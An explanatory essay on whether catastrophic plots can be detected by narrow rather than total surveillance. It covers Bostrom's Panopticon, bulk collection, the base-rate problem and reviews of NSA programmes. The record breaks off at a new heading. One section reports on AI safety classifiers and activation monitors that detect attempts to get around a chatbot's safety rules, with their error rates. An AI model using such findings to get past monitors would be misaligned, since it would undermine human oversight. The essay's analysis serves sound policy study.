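# Can catastrophic plans be detected without reading everyone's private communications?

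## What would the system have to detect, and what counts as reading everyone's messages?

A catastrophic plan is preparation by a person or small group for an attack that could kill anywhere from thousands of people to a large share of humanity. Police forces and intelligence agencies already look for such plans, mostly by watching people they have some reason to suspect. Some writers fear that this will not be enough if technology enables almost anyone to kill on a mass scale, and that the only reliable defence may then be total observation, meaning continuous monitoring of what everyone says and does. Narrow monitoring instead limits whom the system covers, what kind of data it uses, what questions its operators may use the data to answer, or what they may report. Whether narrow monitoring could detect catastrophic plans depends on what outsiders can observe of a plot, and on what counts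 as reading somebody's messages, which can mean several quite different acts.

### Why detection has to come before the act

States handle most crime after the fact. Police investigate, courts punish, and the prospect of punishment deters others. Deterrence does not prevent every murder, but society survives the ones it fails to stop. Catastrophic plans are different because society may not survive a failure to stop one, or may survive only after enormous loss, and because some would-be attackers do not care what happens to them afterwards.

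The philosopher Nick Bostrom built a general argument on this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from acting illegally, no authority can reliably solve the gravest problems between states, and human motives vary as widely as they do now. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade.

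Surveillance matters most for what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that a few ill-disposed people would almost certainly devastate civilisation with it. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual", meaning those who would act to destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Even the certainty of being caught would not deter them. Bostrom guesses that they could plausibly number more than one in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

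Bostrom estimates that halving the residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a new technology would require thousands of attackers or just one. Suppose the number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning four powers of ten. Halving the supply of attackers covers only 0.3 of those four powers, so it averts disaster in roughly 7 or 8 per cent of cases. The same arithmetic seems to apply to a monitoring system that stops half of all plotters, but it applies much less to smaller attacks. If each plot would kill ten thousand people, stopping half the plots saves about half the lives. Bostrom's argument concerns the largest catastrophes (he calls the attacks of 11 September 2001 insignificantly small by his standards), so a system that falls well short of his requirement could still be worth having against smaller attacks.

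### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom thinks a Type-1 vulnerability would demand "preventive policing", the ability to stop any individual or small group, including people whom no threat deters, from carrying out a highly illegal act. He sketches an extreme version called the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and AI software classifies the wearer's hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. When the software finds something suspicious, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a large office complex staffed round the clock. There a "freedom officer" watches and listens, and can question the wearer through the tag or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of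 their own, which includes most indoor spaces. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both human overseers and software check the officers for abuse. Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian name deliberately.

He estimates that if the price of monitoring one person for a year fell to around US$140, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

Bostrom does not say that anyone should build this system. He regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, says almost nothing about the system's dangers because he considers them well known, and "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. He claims only that a general ability to cope with Type-1 technologies would need surveillance of roughly this reach. He thinks lesser measures, such as background checks on laboratory staff or DNA synthesis through a few closely watched providers,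 give partial protection against particular threats. He also mentions a reduced Panopticon in which only "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag.

Bostrom argues that whether any kind of surveillance would catch a plotter in time depends on how long it takes to put the technology to destructive use, how observable the actions are, and whether an observer can tell them apart from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit. In one of his examples, someone can make a bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, which gives the authorities only a few hours, and owning glass and batteries isn't suspicious. In another, a semi-skilled team of five needs a year to produce a pathogen. They have to talk, buy things and practise, so there is much more to observe. But much of this activity will resemble that of an ordinary biology student, and because real plotters are so rare, false alarms become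 a serious problem.

A person working alone may send no messages about the plan, in which case reading every message on earth would not reveal it. The Panopticon avoids this problem by recording hands and objects, which makes it much larger than a system for reading communications.

### Five steps that "reading" runs together

An objection to "reading everyone's messages" might be an objection to any of the following.

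1. Data exist. A phone company keeps a record of a call, or a message sits on somebody's phone. Most conversation at a kitchen table leaves no record; the freedom tag would create one.
2. Someone collects the data, that is, copies them into a store that the monitoring authority controls.
3. Software scans the data for a name, a phrase, a pattern or a meaning.
4. The software flags a few items and passes over the others.
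5. A person looks at the flagged items.

Scanning can come before collection. *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), a National Research Council study of the technical options open to American intelligence agencies, describes how this works. Many people's traffic shares the same fibre or radio channel, so the equipment has to filter every passing item by machine to find the wanted ones. Even a search for one suspect's email can therefore involve scanning the email of strangers who use the same cable. The equipment discards the unwanted items within minutes or hours, and the Council counts data as collected only once the government stores them.

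A British dispute shows that people can disagree about what counts as mass surveillance depending on whether they focus on interception, automated checking or human reading. After Edward Snowden leaked classified documents in 2013, the UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examined GCHQ, the British electronic-interception agency. Its report, *Privacy and Security Inquiry* (2015), reports that the internet then ran over about 100,000 "bearers", channels within fibre-optic cables. GCHQ tapped a very small percentage of these, discarded much of what it found, and had analysts open only a "very tiny percentage" of what it kept. The committee concluded that this was not blanket surveillance. The campaign group Privacy International, in *Intelligence and Security Committee Report Exonerates GCHQ For Mass Surveillance Activities*, took the same findings as official confirmation of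 mass surveillance, since GCHQ was intercepting billions of communications a day and checking them against thousands of search criteria. According to a news account, *UK report finds spies snooping on thousands of e-mails* (2015), analysts read thousands of private communications a day, or very roughly one for every million intercepted. The two sides hardly differ on these facts, but the committee gave most weight to how little GCHQ selected and read, while Privacy International gave most weight to how much its machines took in and checked.

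Lawyers have divided along similar lines. When the same British system came before the European Court of Human Rights in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the government argued that the agency meaningfully interferes with privacy only when it selects a communication for examination. The court held instead that interference begins at interception and grows with each stage. The interference is not particularly significant if the agency immediately discards the material, and the need for safeguards is highest when an analyst examines someone's messages. An American appeals court took a comparable view of phone records in 2015. According to the emptywheel blog post *Did the Second Circuit Decision Also Blow Up SPCMA?* (2015), the court treated collection as a seizure, an injury separate from any later search by a person or a computer.

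Official definitions of "collection" differ, which makes this harder to follow. Lee and Perlin (2019), in *What Does 'Collection' Mean?*, compared American intelligence manuals and found three definitions of when collection happened. Under the Defense Department's 2016 manual, information was collected when the department received it. Under the department's 1982 manual, it was collected when somebody processed it into intelligible form. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the same department, counted a communication as collected only when the agency selected it for further use. An agency using the NSA's definition could truthfully deny "collecting" a vast store of messages that it had gathered and kept. The Council's definition, storage under government control, is closer to what most people would mean by the word.

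### Whose data, and what kind

Bulk collection gathers data on many people, most of them not suspected of anything, while targeted collection is limited to people or accounts that investigators have already singled out for a stated reason. The National Research Council distinguishes the two by the proportion of the collected data that concerns people of no interest, rather than by the size of the database, but it found no precise threshold. Some filters fit neither description well. One of the Council's examples is an instruction to keep every search-engine query containing the word "sarin". It names no suspect and requires software to check everybody's queries, but it would store relatively few of them.

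The case for bulk methods rests on the need to find plotters whom agencies don't already know about. As the Intelligence and Security Committee put it, agencies can use targeted interception only after they have discovered that a threat exists.

Content is the substance of a message, such as the words of an email or the sound of a call. Metadata is the information about who sent it to whom, when, from where and by what means. For a phone call, the Council lists the two numbers, the time and the duration; for an email, it counts the addresses as metadata but the subject line as content. In one of its invented examples, a call ends and the person who received it rings a third number nineteen seconds later, which might mean that somebody is relaying a message. The Intelligence and Security Committee found a grey area between content and metadata, which includes the web domains a person visits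 and the location data from a smartphone, and wanted stronger safeguards for it. The European Court of Human Rights observed that when an agency holds metadata in bulk, analysis of contacts, movements and browsing can paint an "intimate picture" of a person, even where the content is encrypted.

Only the sender's and recipient's devices can undo end-to-end encryption, so neither the company carrying a message nor an agency that taps the cable can read it. The company may still know who wrote to whom. This protection is now common. In May 2026 it reached messages between Apple and Android phones sent over RCS, the successor to SMS text messaging (Klosowski, *Victory! End-to-End Encrypted RCS Comes to Apple and Android Chats*, 2026). Encryption also shapes the law on scanning. In July 2026 the EU extended until 2028 a regime that allows companies to scan users' messages (Euronews, *EU temporarily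 extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). Earlier that month, the European Parliament had taken the position that the regime should exclude end-to-end encrypted chats (Euronews, *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime*, 2026). Bostrom's tags would bypass the encryption, because a camera around the user's neck records whatever is on the screen.

### The sniffing dog

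In a 2018 talk at Effective Altruism Global, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the trade-off between privacy and security, the usual way of discussing surveillance, is not fixed. He gave the example of a police officer facing someone whose bag may contain a bomb. The officer can open the bag and see everything inside, or leave it shut and learn nothing. If he has a dog that can smell explosives, he can open the bag only when the dog barks. He gets the security of a search, and the owner of an innocent bag keeps its contents private. Garfinkel argued that software could screen data in the same way before any person looks at them, and that cryptography can in some cases let software analyse records that nobody has collected in readable form. He also called it implausible to deny the trade-off outright.

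The analogy with a bomb-sniffing dog rests on four assumptions. Garfinkel says the ideal case requires a dog with perfect accuracy, since errors mean searching innocent people's bags or missing bombs. He also assumes that the bag's owner can see that the officer used a dog and hear whether it barked, whereas software on a distant server leaves no evidence of a scan unless somebody designs it to. The other two assumptions are unstated. One is that a plan leaves traces in words or purchases as distinctive as the smell of explosives, which is far from obvious. The other is that the search target is hard to change. A dog trained on explosives can't be retrained overnight to find political leaflets, but an operator can change a search term in seconds, which is why many people fear abuse.

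Still, the dog example shows why "without reading everyone's private communications" needs a more exact meaning. If reading means that a person looks, even the High-tech Panopticon does not read everyone's communications, because its officers watch only the feeds that software relays to them. Few people would find that reassuring, because the Panopticon still creates, collects and scans data on everyone. Only the flagging and the human viewing are selective. A dog at a checkpoint scans every bag, but nobody collects anything. A detective who reads one suspect's letters leaves everyone else alone but misses anyone who is not yet a suspect. The question for any proposed system is which of the five steps (the existence of data, collection, scanning by machine, flagging, viewing by a person) must cover everyone for it to find a catastrophic plan in time.

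## Can rare plotters be picked out of a whole population by their patterns?

One proposal for finding plotters whom nobody suspects is to have software scan records on everybody and flag the people who behave as plotters do. Jeff Jonas, a scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, called this pattern-based analysis in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006). They contrasted it with subject-based analysis, which traces links outward from a person or thing that investigators already know about. They accepted that searching for patterns helps shops find customers and banks find fraud, but thought it would fail against terrorists because terrorism offers too few examples to learn from and false alarms would far outnumber the real finds.

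### How software learns a pattern

Anomaly detection flags statistically unusual behaviour. An analyst chooses measurements, such as how many calls people make, where they travel and what they buy. Software estimates how these measurements vary across the population and which tend to go together. It then scores each person by how far their measurements are from those of most people. For a single measurement, the score might be the number of standard deviations from the average. The operator sets a threshold, and the software flags everyone who scores above it.

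A search for anomalies uses no information about plotting. If the operator sets the threshold to flag the most unusual 0.1 per cent of 100 million adults, the software will flag 100,000 people whether the country contains ten plotters or none. Adding more checks increases the number of people flagged. If the software runs a hundred unrelated checks, each of which flags 0.1 per cent of people, about 9.5 per cent of the population will be flagged at least once. Plotters can also try to look ordinary. Jonas and Harper point out that the hijackers of 11 September 2001 had bank accounts, driving licences and registered cars, and argue that a search for anomalies could do worse than a random search.

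A National Research Council committee of scientists, lawyers and security experts reached a similar view in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008). It expected unusual patterns to point to harmless activities far more often than to terrorism, producing more false leads than any reasonable number of investigators could check. It called the automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal".

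Supervised classification starts from labelled examples instead. To build a detector for card fraud, engineers collect past transactions known to be fraudulent or genuine and describe each one by features such as its amount, time and type of shop. An algorithm adjusts the weight it gives each feature until its scores separate the two groups as well as possible. The engineers then test it on transactions they held back, measure how often it misses fraud and how often it flags genuine purchases, and choose the score above which a transaction will be blocked. Lowering this threshold catches more fraud but also blocks more genuine purchases.

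This method is well suited to card fraud. Thieves stole and used about 1 per cent of the 900 million cards in circulation in the United States each year, according to the security technologist Bruce Schneier (*Data Mining for Terrorists*, 2006). A false alarm leads only to a phone call from the bank. The call also shows whether the alarm was right, which gives the engineers another labelled example.

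There are almost no past catastrophic plots for an algorithm to learn from. Jonas and Harper counted one or two major terrorist incidents every few years, each planned differently from the last. An algorithm given ten plotters and thousands of features will find features that all ten share by coincidence, such as the same phone company, and treat them as signs of guilt. There are also no further plotters to test it on. The 2008 committee suggested adding invented plotters, or the real records of the September 11 hijackers, to a large database to see whether the software finds them. It considered passing this test a minimum requirement, since a detector that recognises past plots may still miss an unprecedented one. The National Research Council also found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the American programmes then in use.

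The committee was more hopeful about patterns that analysts work out themselves. An attack on a particular target may leave the attacker few options, and analysts can search for the steps those options require. They can also search for the methods used in earlier plots. If plotters learn to avoid these methods, they have to rely on untried ones, which the committee considered a real gain.

### The arithmetic of a rare crime

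Suppose that someone builds a good detector anyway. Write N for the number of adults, b for the base rate of plotters, s for the detector's sensitivity and f for its false positive rate. The population contains b × N plotters, and the detector flags s × b × N of them. It also contains (1 − b) × N innocent people, of whom the detector flags f × (1 − b) × N. The chance that a flagged person is a plotter equals the plotters' share of all the people flagged. N cancels, which leaves Bayes' rule:

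P(plotter, given a flag) = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

If ten people in a population of 100 million adults are plotters, a detector with 99 per cent sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent will flag 9.9 of the plotters on average, along with about 100,000 innocent people. A flagged person therefore has about a one in 10,000 chance of being a plotter.

A flag from the detector is still strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds that someone is a plotter by s/f, which here is 990. But the odds started at one to ten million, so a flag raises them only to about one to 10,000. For half of all flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about as low as the base rate, or one in ten million. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector was this good, engineers would have to run it on about 30 million innocent people without a single false alarm.

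Schneier's 2006 calculation was more pessimistic. He assumed that people in the United States generate a trillion events a year, such as emails, calls and purchases, or about ten per person per day, and that ten of the trillion belong to real plots. A system that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of innocent events would raise a billion false alarms for every plot, or 27 million a day. If it wrongly flagged only one in a million, the police would still face about 2,750 false alarms a day.

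Readers commenting on the essay objected that he had counted events when the aim was to find people. The objection seems right. A plotter generates many events, and software that combines the evidence on each person may do much better than software that judges each email alone. But a low error rate per event can hide a high one per person. If someone produces ten events a day and a detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them at random, that person has a 97 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within a year. A false positive rate per message is therefore no guide to how many people a system will flag unless its designers also say how many messages it checks and how it combines the results.

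The worked example's ten plotters may also be too many. Sageman (2021), in *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate*, put the number of new "global neojihadi" terrorists in Western countries at about 3 per 100 million people a year. With three plotters, a flagged person's chance of being one falls to about one in 34,000. Sageman counted only one movement, so terrorists of all kinds are more numerous, but few of them plan to kill thousands. Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million is willing to destroy civilisation, which would mean more than 100 among 100 million adults. With 100 such people, a flagged person's chance of being one would be about one in a thousand. Most of them presumably have no plot under way, since the easy means of destruction that Bostrom imagines do not yet exist.

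Jonas and Harper describe one real attempt at such a search. After the September 11 attacks, Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, used profiling software to look for people in America with possible ties to terrorism. Ethnicity and religion were among his main criteria. His final list of the biggest threats had 1,200 names, including those of five hijackers. Jonas and Harper call this a false positive rate of more than 99 per cent, meaning the share of people on the list who were innocent. The people wrongly listed made up about 0.0004 per cent of the American population, a far smaller share than the detector in the worked example wrongly flagged. If the police had received the list a month before the attacks, they could have investigated everyone on it.

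But Asher drew up the list after the attacks, when he knew who the hijackers were and how they had operated, and he still missed fourteen of the nineteen. His criteria would have been poor at identifying other plotters. Harper (2007) told the US Senate in *Written Questions for Jim Harper* that only a very badly designed programme would search by religion or national origin, because terrorists come from many countries and any religion or none.

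### What happened with air passengers

Europe has screened whole populations of travellers for several years, so real error figures exist. Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking records to a national unit before each flight to or from a country outside the EU. Software checks the records against police databases of wanted people and objects, and against "pre-determined criteria", which are rules that officials base on the habits of known offenders. The European Commission (2020) gives examples such as a booking through a travel agency that traffickers favour, a route longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, or luggage that doesn't fit the length of the stay. An official must review every match before anyone acts on it.

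In 2019 the software flagged 0.59 per cent of passengers, and reviewers sent 0.11 per cent on to the police or other authorities, discarding about four in five of those flagged. In 2018 the shares were 0.25 and 0.04 per cent, and reviewers discarded about five in six. The Court of Justice of the EU cited the five-in-six figure when it ruled on the directive, according to *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court*, by the digital-rights group EDRi. EDRi thought the figure was ample proof that the method was unfit for its purpose. The court disagreed, but its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) required states to limit the screening to what is strictly necessary.

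National figures vary widely. *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, by the Austrian campaign group epicenter.works, reports that Austria's unit received 7.6 million passenger records in its first months in 2019. The software produced about 490 hits a day, and officials confirmed 51 matches over the whole period, or one for every several hundred hits. The Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* puts the number of passengers screened in Germany in 2024 at about 153 million. Comparing their data with databases produced 207,409 hits, of which officials passed on about 90,000.

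These figures provide little evidence about how well screening detects unknown plotters. German police arrested 1,525 people that year as a result of the screening, according to heise's *BKA* (2025), a news report, but the interventions it lists followed alerts from existing warrants and search notices. Matching a name to a warrant is subject-based analysis, and many of its errors come from two people sharing a name. Officials do use the travel rules to search for people not already known to police, but mostly for drug and human traffickers, who are common enough for officials to learn their habits. The figures also leave out the offenders the software missed, so nobody can calculate its sensitivity from them.

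### Screening in stages

Defenders of pattern searches reply that nobody would act on a single test. Doctors often screen many people with a cheap test and give a more accurate one only to those who test positive. Kim Taipale, who appeared at the same Senate hearing as Harper, proposed a similar design for counterterrorism. It starts with a group in which plotters are more common than in the general population. A permissive first test removes most of the group, and a more accurate, more expensive test examines the rest. Investigators then follow links from the confirmed cases to find plotters the earlier tests had missed. Taipale said that early research on such designs showed far fewer false positives and almost no missed cases, though he wanted further research on real systems.

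How much a second test helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose it has the same sensitivity and false positive rate as the first in the population at large. If its errors are independent of the first test's, it will wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of the 100,000 innocent people whom the first test flagged, or 100 people. If the two tests tend to make the same mistakes, it might wrongly flag 20 per cent of them, or 20,000 people.

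| Stage | Plotters still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 10 | 99,999,990 | 1 in 10 million |
| After one test | 9.9 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| After a second test with independent errors | 9.8 | about 100 | about 1 in 11 |
| After a second test that wrongly flags 20% of those left | 9.8 | about 20,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |

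Successive tests are unlikely to be completely independent. One test may flag a virologist for what she buys and another for what she reads, when her work innocently explains both. Two programs that use similar data will tend to flag the same people. A check that uses a different kind of evidence should do better, such as a call to the virologist's laboratory, which might settle the matter in minutes.

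Harper thought Taipale's design came close to cheating by beginning with a group known to contain more terrorists, because an agency looking for unknown terrorists does not know which group that is. This objection is fair for terrorism in general but weaker where an attack needs rare skills or equipment, since the relevant group is then easier to name in advance. Harper also warned that agencies would collect more data on everyone who failed the first test, so staging reduces the number of people investigated but increases the intrusion on those who remain. He suspected that the design's effectiveness came from following links.

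### Starting from a known suspect

Bayes' rule supports Harper's suspicion. Suppose that investigators know of one plotter, who has 100 contacts, and that one of these contacts is an accomplice. The base rate among the contacts is 1 per cent, a hundred thousand times higher than in the worked example. The same detector would almost certainly flag the accomplice, and would have only about a one in ten chance of flagging anyone innocent. A flagged contact would then be about 91 per cent likely to be the accomplice. Since the detector is no more accurate than before, the whole gain comes from limiting the search to a known plotter's contacts.

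Jonas and Harper's main example is the September 11 plot. American intelligence knew that Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar had attended a terrorist planning meeting in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000. When the FBI began searching for al-Mihdhar in August 2001, it assigned one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days to open a case. Al-Hazmi's name and address were in the San Diego telephone directory. The two men had lived together there, and other hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers, a credit card and a frequent-flyer number with one another. Jonas and Harper admit this is hindsight, but think ordinary searches starting from these two names could have exposed enough of the group to derail the attack.

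Links to a suspect quickly become less useful with distance. If everyone has 100 contacts and few of them overlap, about 10,000 people are within two steps of a suspect and about a million are within three, so plotters are again a tiny fraction of the group. Harper called this the Kevin Bacon principle, after the game of connecting any film actor to Bacon through shared films. Link analysis also needs a first suspect, and someone who works alone and is unknown to the police may have no link to anyone the police know about.

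### Classifiers built on language models

Jonas and Harper wrote long before language models could read a message and judge what it meant. Engineers can tell a language model in words what to look for, which partly makes up for the lack of past plots to learn from. The closest measured evidence comes from AI and cybersecurity systems that look for harmful requests or attacks.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters for the chatbot Claude that block attempts to get around its safety rules. On 5,000 randomly chosen real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. If nearly all of these were false alarms, a filter with the same error rate would wrongly flag about 380,000 conversations when checking one from each of 100 million adults.

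Newer systems work in stages. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a lightweight check on the model's internal activity comes first, followed by a stronger combination of classifiers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar cascade with two thresholds, in which a language model that needs more computing power judges only the cases that the lightweight check leaves uncertain. Both designs are close to what Taipale had in mind, although they were built to save computing power as well as to reduce errors.

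A classifier's results depend heavily on what it has to distinguish. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an AI model's internal activity for signs that a user is preparing a cyberattack. The monitor flagged few of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some of them very long, and at one setting it cut the share of attacks that succeeded unflagged from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent. On single requests, ordinary language-model classifiers did better than the monitor when the researchers allowed few false alarms.

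*An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models as detectors of attacks on websites. The models wrongly flagged 28 to 40 per cent of the harmless cases, while Burp Suite, a conventional scanner, flagged none of the 75 and caught 104 of the 117 attacks. One detector in the study caught 113 of the attacks and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the ordinary harmless cases, but it also flagged 45 of the 57 harmless cases that resembled attacks, or 79 per cent. Innocent people who have already failed one test for plotting are likely to resemble plotters in a similar way, so a second test may wrongly flag more than the assumed 20 per cent of them.

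Better classifiers could still greatly reduce the problem. A false positive rate of 0.001 per cent would cut the number of innocent people flagged in the worked example from 100,000 to 1,000. But tests on 75, 750 or even 5,000 harmless cases cannot show that a classifier's error rate is that low. The task in these tests is also easier than finding a plotter, because a request for help with a cyberattack is itself what the classifier is meant to detect, whereas a plotter's messages may each be innocuous.

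### What a false alarm costs

Another reply is that stopping a plot that could kill a million people is worth troubling many thousands of innocent people with false alarms. How strong this argument is depends on what happens to the people the software flags.

Suppose a flag leads only to a second look, in which an official spends two hours on the records. In the worked example, 100,000 second looks would take about 120 full-time staff a year. That is affordable, and Germany's passenger unit already handles twice as many hits. Each person flagged has a one in 10,000 chance of being a plotter. If each plot would kill a million people and a second look would reliably expose it, each look would save about 100 lives on average. Even if such a plot arose only once a century, the average would be about a tenth of a life, which still seems worth two hours' work.

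Schneier's critics make much the same point with smaller numbers. In *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, Schneier (2006) posted a calculation in which a system flagged 3,000 innocent people and each person on its list had a 23 per cent chance of being a terrorist. The calculation's conclusion was that the system was useless, because 23 per cent is worse than a coin flip. This seems wrong, because the list would contain about 900 terrorists among 3,900 names, which would be very useful to police. Schneier later shared a similar argument against software meant to detect hostile intent at airports, in *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy*. Readers replied that airports already search everyone, so using the software only to choose who is searched thoroughly could spare most travellers some trouble.

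This defence of second looks is weak because it assumes that they would find the plotters. Nobody has measured the sensitivity of any detector on catastrophic plots, and the 99 per cent figure is invented for the example. If the true figure were 1 per cent, the benefit would be about a hundred times smaller. Even if a detector flags a careful plotter, two hours with that person's records may not reveal the plot. Jonas and Harper, and also Sageman, add that investigators who chase false alarms have less time for genuine leads. A poor detector may therefore allow attacks that the same staff could have stopped by other means.

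Second looks also reduce privacy, since they involve a person opening someone's records. Garfinkel's bomb-sniffing dog protects the privacy of innocent people because it seldom barks at their bags, but the detector in the worked example flags about 10,000 innocent people for every plotter. The 2008 committee considered a comparable case, a checkpoint scanner that reports only whether someone is carrying a weapon, and concluded that nothing similar could work for terrorists without a near-perfect profile of one. Any realistic system would expose innocent people's records to analysts.

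Even a public frightened by nuclear attacks would have reason to reject arrests based on one very good detector. Bostrom predicts, without endorsing the policy, that if home-made nuclear bombs had already ruined a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. One test in the worked example flags about 10,000 innocent people per plotter, and two tests with overlapping errors flag about 2,000. Only the pair with fully independent errors does better than a hundred to one, flagging about ten. For a single test to reach a hundred to one, its false positive rate would have to be about one in 100,000, or about three in a million with Sageman's base rate.

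Meyerson (2009), in *Risks, Rights, Statistics and Compulsory Measures*, examined laws that let the state coerce people because of what they will probably do, and rejected two arguments that play down the wrong done to those who were never dangerous. According to Sageman, these people would mostly be open sympathisers with a violent cause who will never commit violence unless a government agent entraps them, and some of them face harassment or prosecution. One of Schneier's readers noted that people wrongly flagged are more likely than others to know a real terrorist. If the police treat them badly, they may be less willing to report one.

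The 2008 committee recommended that no one be arrested, searched or denied rights solely because of a data-mining result. It thought the software's proper use was to help people decide where to send scarce investigators.

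## What has uncovered plots in practice?

Researchers and official reviewers have studied hundreds of terrorism cases to find out what first brought each plotter to the authorities' attention. In the American cases it was usually an informant, a tip or some other conventional lead, and hardly ever bulk collection. A British review was much more favourable to bulk collection, largely because it covered different programmes and addressed a different question. Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary terrorism. Very few people have come close to a catastrophic attack, so their cases need to be examined separately.

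### How 225 cases began

After Snowden's leaks in 2013, the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency's surveillance programmes had supplied critical leads against more than 50 potential terrorist events. Bergen, Sterman and colleagues (2014) at the think tank New America checked such claims against the public record in *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* They listed 225 people, recruited or inspired by al-Qaeda or a like-minded group, who since September 2001 had either been charged with a terrorism crime by the American authorities or been killed. They used court records and news reports to work out how each investigation began.

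| What began the investigation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tip from family or local community | 40 | 17.8% |
| Informant | 36 | 16.0% |
| Report of suspicious activity from someone else | 19 | 8.4% |
| Intelligence from the CIA, FBI or another source outside the NSA | 18 | 8.0% |
| Routine police work | 12 | 5.3% |
| The suspect's own publicity | 9 | 4.0% |
| NSA surveillance of foreigners abroad (Section 702) | 10 | 4.4% |
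| NSA bulk phone records (Section 215) | 4 | 1.8% |
| NSA surveillance under an unknown authority | 3 | 1.3% |
| Nothing until a violent incident | 12 | 5.3% |
| Unclear | 62 | 27.6% |

Excluding the 62 unclear cases, family and community tips started about a quarter of the cases, and NSA surveillance of every kind started about a tenth. The table counts people rather than plots, which matters most in the small rows. For example, the four people in the phone-records row all belonged to one group, which had sent money to Somalia and planned no attack.

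An informant who talks someone into a plot, as Sageman says sometimes happens, would also count here as a successful method of detection. The list includes only people the authorities eventually identified, so it doesn't show how many tips led nowhere or how many plotters gave up unnoticed.

The government may also have hidden the NSA's part in some cases. Bergen and colleagues mention that the Drug Enforcement Administration had trained agents to conceal the role of a unit that analysed metadata. They thought officials were unlikely to hide major successes while trying to save the programmes, which seems reasonable.

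A critic writing for Lawfare, a website on national-security law, called the study "fatally flawed". It does have a serious limitation, because it lists only Americans and people in the United States. The NSA mostly gathers intelligence abroad, and the list leaves out any plot that the agency helped another country stop.

### American phone records

The NSA's phone-records programme is the clearest test of bulk collection, because reviewers with security clearance could examine the successes claimed for it. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the agency collected call metadata, but not content, from certain American telephone companies and kept the records for five years. The records covered a large share of the population, but analysts had to start each search from a number they had specific grounds to link with terrorism, much as a detective starts from a suspect, and then follow its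 contacts outwards.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent agency that reviews American counterterrorism programmes. For its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014), the Board's members read classified files, questioned the agencies and watched the NSA demonstrate the system. The agencies had by then compiled a list of 54 successes, 12 of which involved the phone records. The Board examined all 12 and asked whether narrower methods could have achieved the same result.

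In seven cases the records added or confirmed details about suspects whom investigators already knew. In five they helped show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts, and in four they produced quick leads during an urgent investigation. Some cases fell into more than one of these groups. The Board found no case in which the records directly helped discover or disrupt a plot. It also found no investigation of a threat to the United States in which they made "a concrete difference" to the outcome.

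The NSA's phone-records programme arguably identified an unknown suspect in only one case, that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who sent about $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab. The NSA found him by tracing contacts from a Somali number it was already tracking. Officials had defended the programme partly on grounds of speed, but Bergen and colleagues point out that the FBI waited two months before tapping his phone.

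Najibullah Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway in 2009 was the government's most prominent example of a plot uncovered by surveillance. The NSA found it by monitoring the email address of a single known al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. An unknown person in the United States wrote to that address, urgently asking for advice about explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York. He learned of the investigation, abandoned the plan and flew home, where agents arrested him a week later. The bulk phone records contributed one number, which belonged to an accomplice the FBI already knew about.

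The Board accepted that intelligence work is cumulative and that a tool can be useful without supplying the decisive clue. But it thought a programme reaching nearly every American needed a stronger justification, such as unique value that outweighed the intrusion.

This was a test of bulk metadata with incomplete records. According to officials quoted in the press in 2014, the NSA was by then collecting only 20 to 30 per cent of American call data, because people had moved to mobile phones. With more complete records the NSA might have done better, but its searches would still have had to start from a suspect unless it had also changed the rules on searching.

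### Monitoring chosen foreigners

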